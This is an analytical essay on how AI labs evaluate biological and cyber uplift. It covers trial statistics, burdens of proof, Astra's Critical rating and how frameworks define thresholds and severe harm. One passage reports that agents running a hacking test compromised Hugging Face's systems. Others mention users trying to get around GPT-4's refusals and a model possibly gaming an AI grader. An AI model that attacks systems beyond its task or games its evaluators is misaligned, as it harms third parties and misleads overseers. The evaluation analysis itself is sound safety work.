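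An expert's score on a written test also understates what the expert can do. A virologist in a laboratory can examine the sample, repeat a step or ask a colleague, none of which the test allows. The virologists' average of 22% partly reflects difficult questions and a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers. A model can beat that average and still get most of the questions wrong. The choice of expert matters too. A model that scored 25% would beat the average virologist but miss OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile.

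A model that falls short of experts can still be dangerous. Most people planning an attack can't ask a virologist for help, because the virologist might refuse or call the police. A model without safeguards won't refuse or report them, and it is available at any hour. Their realistic alternative is a search engine or nothing, so even mediocre advice may be a large improvement. In the first table, novices with the new model do far worse than experts but more than twice as well as novices with a search engine.

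Experts are the right baseline when the attackers in the threat model have what they need except expertise. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the AI model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A test for this threat should compare the model with those specialists on the work the team would hire them to do. A score above the average virologist's would be weak evidence of this threat, because the team could probably hire an average virologist.

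## Detecting an effect or ruling one out

Even a trial with the right baseline can be inconclusive. Novices with a model may do somewhat better than novices without it, but by a margin that could be luck. The developer still has to decide how to treat the model, and that decision depends on whether the model counts as safe until somebody shows that it adds to the danger, or as dangerous until somebody rules that out. With the same data, a developer could clear the model under the first standard and restrict it under the second.

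Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which are meant to establish that a model is below a capability threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to establish that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

### One trial, three rules

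Suppose 9 of 60 novices (15%) succeed at a project without a model, and 15 of another 60 (25%) succeed with one. The difference is 10 percentage points.

A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if that figure is below 5%. Here it is about 17%. A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval here runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the model might slightly lower people's chances or more than double them.

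Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a model really raises success from 15% to 25%, a trial with 60 people per group has only about a 28% chance of a significant result. Raising the power to 80% would take about 250 people per group. To rule out an effect, evaluators also need to set a margin, the smallest increase they would consider unacceptable. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

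The table applies three rules to this trial and to one ten times as large with the same success rates.

| Rule | Add safeguards if | 60 per group (−4 to +24) | 600 per group (+5.5 to +14.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test | The whole interval is above zero | No | Yes |
| Rule-out test with a 15-point margin | The interval reaches 15 points | Yes | No |
| 10-point limit on the estimate | The measured difference is at least 10 points | Yes | Yes |

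The larger trial reverses the results of the first two rules, because its evidence is clear enough to show that the model helps, but by less than 15 points. A developer that wants to release its model without safeguards therefore has a reason to run a small trial under the significance test and a large one under the rule-out test.

The rules differ in how they weigh a missed effect against a needless restriction. Suppose evaluators start with no opinion about the size of the effect. Under the significance test, they add safeguards only when they are at least 97.5% sure that the model helps, which makes sense if a needless restriction is about 39 times as bad as a missed effect (97.5 / 2.5). Under the rule-out test, they add safeguards unless they are at least 97.5% sure that the effect is below the margin, which makes sense if missing a dangerous effect is about 39 times as bad as a needless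 restriction. Using a limit on the estimate makes sense if the two errors are equally bad.

The margin is a further assumption about harm. A 15-point margin accepts up to 15 extra successes for every 100 people who try. That might be tolerable for petty fraud, but not for releasing a dangerous virus. However, smaller margins require much larger trials. If 15% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 15-point margin, about 800 with a 5-point margin and about 20,000 with a 1-point margin. For the worst harms, no feasible trial of the whole project could rule out an unacceptable effect, even if the model had none. Evaluators would need other evidence, for example that the model fails at an essential step.

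### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial whose main conclusion depended on the choice of decision rule. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everybody did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The human graders did not know which answers came from participants with GPT-4.

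On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The students' smaller gains may reflect the refusals as well as their knowledge of biology.

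OpenAI's result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and nothing has an effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, so correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the significance threshold to 0.1%.

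Such a strict limit makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test of the kind OpenAI used has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that lifts the average participant above about 75% of the comparison group. With a limit of 0.1%, the effect would have to lift the average participant above about 87% of that group for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

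Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the correction was wrong for this study because it is designed for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one stands out. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. Marcus also pointed out that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss.

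Marcus is right that a correction, though reasonable for claims about single tasks, should not decide whether the model helped overall. His supporting arguments are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. He also highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the model about 17% of the time. Picking out one task after seeing the results is also what the correction is meant to guard against.

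The words "at most" are a bigger problem than the correction. A non-significant result doesn't set an upper limit on the effect. To say "at most", OpenAI needed the top of a confidence interval and a view on how large a gain would be dangerous. If the footnote refers to the experts, the top of their interval could be as high as about 1.9 points, and whether that is mild depends on what someone could do with that gain.

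Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. Walsh also criticises the scoring, because someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI recognised much of this. It had wanted the evaluation to work as a tripwire, and it wrote that missing a real risk could be far worse than a false alarm, while standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms.

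### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the opposite burden of proof 16 months later. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
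|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

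This reading is reasonable because the groups were small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 is about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, both intervals are much wider. A developer that looked only at the point estimates would have treated the two models alike.

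No result in this trial could have reached the upper limit, the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. The group without a model averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, but Deloitte's testers saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered scores below 50% reassuring and scores above 80% alarming, with more testing needed in between. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so these tasks did not rule out the danger from Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was still below the upper limit and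 released it with ordinary safeguards. That decision depended on giving more weight to the trial and the testers' judgement than to these tasks.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain such weapons. The protections include stronger security. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that they also include automated filters that block a narrow class of harmful information as the model is used. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

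Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and ask how the company reached that decision. Participants in the trial only wrote plans, so it does not show that Opus 4 could help anyone produce a weapon. Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no sign of uplift, though even participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks. The rule Anthropic applied did not require proof of danger, so none of this counts much against the decision.

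### Requiring both significance and size

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the rules. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team, from Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to write attack plans for fictional characters. The character was usually a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, it was a smuggler with $75,000 who tried to obtain and move weapons material.

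One group planned with an unreleased model from the start. Two groups planned with only a search engine, and one of them returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model. Comparing plans written with and without the model measures generative uplift, which is how much the model helps create a plan from scratch. Comparing the returning group's plans before and after revision measures revisionist uplift, which is how much the model helps improve an existing plan.

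In the second comparison, no group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement may come from the extra four hours and a fresh look at the problem. Adding a group that revised its plans on the second day with only a search engine would have separated these effects from the model's.

Gupta and colleagues call uplift material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons show a gain that is significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale. In the example with 60 people per group, the 10-point gain would be large enough but not significant, so the model would pass. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A tenth of that range is 0.9, so their gain would also have narrowly missed the size requirement.

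This rule protects strongly against false alarms but misses many real effects. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured gain will fall below that by chance about half the time. If the two comparisons were independent, both would reach 10% in only a quarter of studies, even before the significance test. Using many measures gives more chances to detect a real effect, but the correction becomes stricter with each one.

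The study also had supporting criteria. Experts judged whether the model's guidance reached expert level, with a limit of 10% of the sampled material. They also estimated each plan's chance of success, and Gupta and colleagues compared these estimates with the record of past plots.

| Domain | Material uplift | Guidance at expert level | Chance of delivering the weapon or material | Limit based on past cases |
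|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model exceeded the limit for expert-level guidance in all four domains, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An evaluator who tested the quality of the model's answers without a comparison group would have flagged all four domains instead of one. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but not the scientific side.

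The radiological finding is less clear than the table suggests. The rule requires both kinds of uplift, but the discussion of the results reports significant gains only for plans written from scratch, and an appendix describes the domain as "slightly above" the threshold. The limits for success also differ greatly between domains. Of 387 known chemical plots, 214 led to the use of an agent, compared with three of 42 radiological plots. A 23% chance of delivery is therefore well above the radiological limit but below the chemical and biological limits.

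Gupta and colleagues report that developers added training against the radiological misuse they had found and updated the filters before broader release. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result is less reassuring if the retest was small, because a rule that requires statistical significance is easier to pass with fewer participants. A confidence interval for the remaining uplift would show whether the safeguards worked or the retest was too small to detect what was left.

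### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI applied the same burden of proof as Anthropic to cybersecurity when it said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Critical roughly means that a model can attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based this on only a few days of internal tests and expert judgement, without a trial or a confidence interval. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as only High.

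Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework requires. The company began isolating test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and better protecting its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that monitoring, previously required for certain training and tests, now covered every use of Astra with tools. By 18 August, many training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the new standard.

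Not all of the delay came from this decision. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The two events led to overlapping security work, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay the August decision caused.

If OpenAI had waited until it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, work on the model would have continued for more than three weeks without the additional controls. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy network also supports the early alarm. But one correct alarm does not show how often such alarms are false, and no similar confirmation exists for Claude Opus 4.

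OpenAI's burden of proof is different in biology, even for the same model. It rates Astra as High as a precaution, and according to the OpenAI system card, further laboratory studies could change this rating. For the Critical level, OpenAI still argues that the model lacks the capability, although it admits that setting thresholds for three of its four tests was difficult. The precaution therefore covers attackers who need only High capability, while for the more severe harm OpenAI treats the model as below the threshold until a test shows otherwise. This may be sensible if Astra is far from Critical in biology, but that depends on how far below the test thresholds it scored and how well the tests represent the threat.

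### The price of each mistake

Precaution is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If they would stop only half of such disasters, the chance has to exceed 2%. With harms this large, waiting for 95% confidence would be hard to justify. But the calculation requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is, which an inconclusive trial does not provide.

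Precautions have considerable drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. In its September announcement, the company also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the access limits will prevent some government agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses that attackers could use.

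This choice is harder in cybersecurity than in biology. A filter that blocks a narrow set of questions about biological weapons inconveniences few people, but defenders often need the same hacking skills as attackers, so a needless restriction can itself lead to successful attacks. Giving vetted defenders access reduces this problem, but a small organisation without a security team may not qualify or know that it should apply.

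A precautionary rating can also last much longer than intended. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution, and its High rating for Astra is still precautionary. If developers never run the studies that could settle whether a model meets the threshold, "cannot rule out" becomes a permanent category, and the next test's result has little effect on the rating.

The burden of proof should depend partly on how easily a decision can be reversed. A developer can relax a filter within days if a larger trial finds no danger, but it cannot recall open weights after publishing them. It should therefore have to rule out more before publishing weights than before releasing a model it can still withdraw. Steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as monitoring, can begin on weak evidence, while a long halt in development or a ban on defensive uses needs a stronger case. OpenAI came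 close to this in its first response to the August tests, when it paused only part of the work while it collected more evidence.

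## How safety frameworks word and place their thresholds

Safety frameworks define which capabilities count as dangerous through capability thresholds, which are short descriptions of what a model could do or help somebody do. A threshold about helping novices requires different tests from one about helping well-funded experts, so a developer partly chooses its threat model when it writes the threshold.

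### Biological and chemical weapons

The table compares the current thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with the one in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Words in quotation marks are the developers' own.

| Threshold | Actor | Help given | Weapon | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating it | Known | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
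| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | Enables the expert, or does all the work | New; for the model alone, also a regulated one | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain it, and use it | Known | "Catastrophic", no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a scarce specialist | New | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
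| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in reference scenarios | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "Severe", no figure |
| Meta, lowest outcome | Small cells with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" | Known, medium-impact | No figure |
| Meta, highest outcome | A highly skilled group with extensive resources | "Meaningfully accelerate" development | New | No figure |

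OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each describe two kinds of danger: many people with little training who use known weapons, and a few capable groups that develop new ones.

Small differences in wording can change which tests are relevant. OpenAI's High level covers help with creating a weapon, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also requires help with using it. A model that could explain how to grow a dangerous organism but not how to spread it could reach OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold also counts help with obtaining a weapon, so SecureBio's test of whether a model helps customers get around the checks on DNA orders is relevant to it.

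The available tests also influence which thresholds exist. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for risks that meet several conditions, one of which is that evaluations can measure them. It keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category without these levels, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That reason is sound for nuclear weapons but less convincing for radiological ones. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, radiological weapons were the only domain in which the model gave material uplift.

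### Replacing a specialist

Anthropic says it changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, and it applied the new version in its Risk Report of 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered models that "significantly help" a team trying to develop such weapons, while the new one covers models that "functionally substitute" for expertise the team lacks. Anthropic's models may already help such a team significantly without meeting the new threshold.

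Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. It considers scarce human expertise the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model has to cover the specialist's work from designing the agent to spreading it, so a model that can only design the agent does not meet the threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objects that the threshold now covers only one path to such a weapon. How much this matters depends on how many teams already have a specialist. Suppose ten teams try to develop a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success without a specialist and a 20% chance with one. Model A replaces the specialist, so every team has a 20% chance. Model B can't replace anybody, but it doubles the chance for teams that already have a specialist, to 40%.

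| Teams that already have a specialist | Expected successes without a model | Added by model A | Added by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 1.60 |

Only model A crosses Anthropic's new threshold. If specialists are as scarce as Anthropic believes, model A is also the more dangerous model. But if most of the teams worth worrying about are state programmes with their own experts, the other model is more dangerous, and the threshold misses it. A second threshold for models that make existing specialists much more productive would catch that model.

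### Cyberattacks

Frameworks are less specific about attackers in cybersecurity.

| Threshold | Actor | Help given | Target | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to carrying out more attacks | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or useful software flaws | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, given at most a goal | Does the whole job | Hardened targets | Same as for High |
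| Google DeepMind | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | Not stated | "Severe", no figure |
| Meta | Not stated | Makes attacks much cheaper or faster | Typically protected organisations, popular software, victims of fraud | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | |

Anthropic's policy has no misuse threshold for cyberattacks, so no score on Cybench or Firefox 147 can cross one. The company can still hold back a model for other reasons, but nobody outside it can predict which result would lead it to do so.

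Of the frameworks covered here, only Meta's explicitly includes large-scale fraud in its thresholds. In one of its scenarios, a model runs scams by choosing victims, winning their trust and moving the money. Hacking tests are nearly irrelevant to this threat, so evaluators would need to measure how many people a model can deceive at a given cost, and whether banks and social networks notice the accounts it uses.

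### OpenAI's cyber thresholds, clause by clause

A model reaches OpenAI's High level by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two examples, automating whole operations and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but introduces them with "including", so a model might qualify in some other way. A model reaches the Critical level by either developing attacks on unknown flaws in many critical systems or carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish.

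| Clause | Tests that bear on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High: removes bottlenecks to scaling | Cost and time per successful attack | How many more attacks real groups would carry out |
| High: automates operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | AISI's simulated networks, CyScenarioBench | What counts as reasonably hardened; how defenders would respond |
| High: automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | FrontierCyber, SEC-Bench Pro, ExploitGym | Whether attackers would want to use these flaws |
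| Critical: working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | FrontierCyber, Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's expert-led tests | The success rate at each level of severity |
| Critical: in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | FrontierCyber, OpenAI's expert-led tests | How many is "many"; which systems are critical |
| Critical: "without human intervention" | OpenAI's expert-led tests, FrontierCyber | How much help with setting up the attack is allowed |
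| Critical: "novel strategies" | No published metric | How new a strategy has to be |
| Critical: whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a goal | Zero Energy | How defenders would respond |

Some benchmarks measure only part of what a threshold clause requires. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 known flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. In each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges, the model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into a working attack. The High threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws together, and separate scores for the two tasks don't measure that.

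Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, combines the two tasks. OpenAI gives the model 22 programs similar to those that protect its own systems. All but one of the programs' flaws were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 programs and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The programs are only a first layer of protection, so breaking one is easier than breaking into a fully protected system.

The strongest published evidence for Critical comes from OpenAI's expert-led tests. The experts set Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but did not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, or helper copies. It took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's security features, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra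 took 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This evidence fits some parts of the first condition better than others. The flaws were previously unknown, and the targets were real and hardened. Human involvement was small, although an attacker working alone might not have noticed that the first browser was the wrong version. The clause about "many" systems is harder to judge from two reported targets. OpenAI did not choose them at random, and even if it had, two successes out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 22% across all such systems, though that could still be many systems. A browser and an operating system are also weak evidence about the equipment in a power station.

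When OpenAI announced its decision, it described a threshold that is easier to meet than the formal one: a model that can exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This description omits the severity levels and the word "critical", and it allows some human guidance. Astra clearly comes closer to meeting it than to meeting the formal threshold. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and might have reached a different conclusion from its own tests alone.

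Placing Astra at Critical was still reasonable, because being wrong about such a model could cause serious harm. But OpenAI's descriptions of the cyber benchmarks don't specify a score that would have kept Astra out of Critical, so outsiders can't tell whether a weaker model with half of Astra's results would also be placed there.

To test whether a model meets the clause about "novel strategies", experts could compare its attack with a catalogue of known ones and grade how much of it was new. But novelty matters mainly because defenders are unprepared for it, so it may be more useful to measure how often existing security products detect the model's attacks. This measurement would also be easier to repeat.

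### Words without numbers

Thresholds depend heavily on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially". The December 2025 assessment of safety frameworks found the phrase "material uplift" used without a figure. An evaluator who measures an uplift of 5 percentage points can't tell from such a phrase whether the model has crossed the threshold, so two developers could use the same word and the same test but make opposite decisions.

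Developers use numbers mostly for individual tests, such as OpenAI's 31% on virology questions and Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for the uplift ratio in its 2025 trial. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model is far enough below the threshold. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

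These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a policy, since the benchmark may be useless within a year. They are weaker reasons for leaving out the size of the effect. A policy could define "significantly help" as, for example, doubling the share of novices who complete a project, and let evaluators choose the project. The definition would still apply when the test changed. Without such a definition, a developer can decide what "significantly" means after seeing the results.

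OpenAI's document for Californian and European law comes closer to a measurable threshold in one respect. Its second cyber tier largely repeats the High level but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Specifying small organisations lets evaluators choose a realistic budget, since a small organisation could afford the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy but not millions of dollars for further training. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable, but it doesn't quantify "substantial".

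### Early-warning scores

The real threshold is hard to measure, so developers often set a score on an easier test that they expect a model to reach before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind calls this score an alert threshold. Models below it can go ahead, while those above it need closer study. OpenAI uses some of its automated tests similarly, as rule-out evaluations.

The gap between the warning score and the threshold must exceed the progress a model can make between tests. An early version of Anthropic's policy set this gap at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic tested its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. A model just below the warning score could therefore gain a fourfold increase before its next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach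 the threshold. Anthropic later dropped the sixfold gap because it could not confidently predict such distances.

An indicative score can also be too high to give an early warning. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model designs DNA that a particular protein will bind to, and competes with a free program called Ledidi. After asking 20 outside experts, OpenAI set the indicative score at a 90% win rate, because it thought that only a large advantage over such a simple tool would mark a real change. A model that won 80% of the time would be more useful than Ledidi but would not trigger a warning. Astra won 11.27% of the time, slightly less than Sol. OpenAI is replacing the test because another AI system judges the designs, and a high score might only show that the model had learned to copy that system's mistakes.

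A score above the warning level becomes less informative as harmless models improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and every dangerous model scores above the level. If 10% of harmless models also score above it, such a score raises the chance of danger to 71%. If 80% of harmless models do, it raises the chance only to 24%. A score below the level would rule out the danger either way, but few new models would score that low in the second case.

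When a model scores above every warning level, the developer can treat it as dangerous, build harder tests or rely on expert judgement. OpenAI has done all three. It has given models precautionary ratings, and when models became too good at two sets of hacking tests it had used for the High level, it replaced those tests with harder benchmarks and expert-led tests.

Anthropic relies heavily on people to test whether a model has reached its threshold for novel weapons. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, found that this conclusion depends mostly on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. In these sessions, the model did not show enough strategic judgement, produce ideas at an expert's level or give well-calibrated technical guidance.

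Such sessions come closer to the wording of the threshold than a multiple-choice test does, because a specialist's work includes judgement and original ideas. But other researchers can't easily repeat them, and the result depends on which experts take part and how well they use the model. Developers could reduce this dependence by giving the experts answers from several models and from human specialists without revealing the source. If the experts rated the specialists' answers no higher than those of a model that everyone agrees is harmless, their ratings would be weak evidence about the new model.

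### What counts as severe harm

The thresholds also depend on how much damage a developer considers severe. Some definitions differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI, document for California and the EU | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
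| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No separate figure |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure |

The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. That is ten times California's $1 billion threshold, but it would take at least 20 such attacks to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework. California's definition therefore requires a developer to consider a criminal gang that could repeat NotPetya once, while the main concern under OpenAI's is a much larger attack or a great many smaller ones.

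Whether a given success rate matters can depend on how a framework defines severe harm. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The chance of at least one success is 64%, which is alarming if severe harm starts at $1 billion. But if it starts at $200 billion, the attacker couldn't cause severe harm even if all 20 attempts succeeded. At the same success rate, it would take about 4,000 attempts on average to cause that much damage.

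OpenAI's limit is higher than California's, but it could cover some harm that California's leaves out, because it doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident. A thousand attacks that each caused $300 million in damage would total $300 billion. None would reach California's limit, but they would count under OpenAI's definition if it adds up separate attacks, which would fit the High level's focus on scale. A developer worried about many medium-sized attacks should look at cost per success and the number of vulnerable targets, while one worried about a single disaster should look at the worst attack the model can carry out.

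California's law also counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so end-to-end tests such as Zero Energy are more relevant here than trials of how much a model helps a human hacker. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense instead of the statutory one, with existential threats as one example. Anthropic deals with California's figures in a separate document.

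Developers following the EU Code define measurable tiers of risk and choose the figures themselves. Each developer can adapt its tiers to its models, but two developers can both comply with the code while tolerating very different amounts of harm.

OpenAI's two documents are hard to reconcile. The minimum number of deaths for severe harm is about 40 times as high in the Preparedness Framework as in the legal document, if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Yet the top cyber tier and the top two biological tiers have almost the same wording in both. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the amount of harm, they should be lower in the legal document, because helping somebody kill 50 people takes a less capable model than helping somebody kill thousands. OpenAI may have other reasons for keeping the tiers aligned, such as running a single set of tests, but then the harm figures have little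 influence on where the thresholds lie.

### Working backwards from expected harm

A developer can instead start with the amount of harm it is prepared to accept and calculate the threshold from that. The basic formula is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose each successful attack of a certain kind causes $500 million of damage. Without the model, 200 criminal groups try it each year and 1% succeed, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. With the model, 300 groups try and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm by $3.5 billion, to $4.5 billion a year.

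Now suppose the developer decides that the model may add at most $1 billion a year. The total can then be at most $2 billion a year, or four successful attacks. With 300 groups trying, the success rate can't exceed 1.3%. If the model leads no new groups to try, the limit is 2%. The capability threshold therefore depends partly on how many more groups try because of the model, which capability tests do not measure.

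*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, turns this kind of calculation into six steps:

1. Describe a scenario, including the attacker, the target and the steps to harm.
2. Break it into quantities that experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on a hacking benchmark.
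5. Estimate how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the quantities into an estimate of total harm.

In the example, experts might judge that a model able to solve 40% of a set of hacking puzzles would raise the groups' success rate to 1.3%. The developer could then use 40% as its threshold on that benchmark. The fifth step is the weakest, because few studies link benchmark scores to success in real attacks.

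*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) also tries to derive thresholds from risk, and finds that biological uplift differs by stage. This matters because a limit on the whole project does not set a fixed limit for each stage. Suppose a project requires planning, production and delivery, with independent success rates of 20%, 10% and 50%. The project then has a 1% chance of success, and the developer will accept 2%.

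If a model raises the success rate for production to 12% and does not affect delivery, planning can rise to 33% before the project reaches the limit. If the model raises production to 20%, the project is at the limit, and any improvement in planning would push it over. The highest safe score on a planning test therefore depends on the score on the production test. A developer that gives each test its own fixed threshold could approve a model that scores below every threshold but makes the whole project much more likely to succeed.

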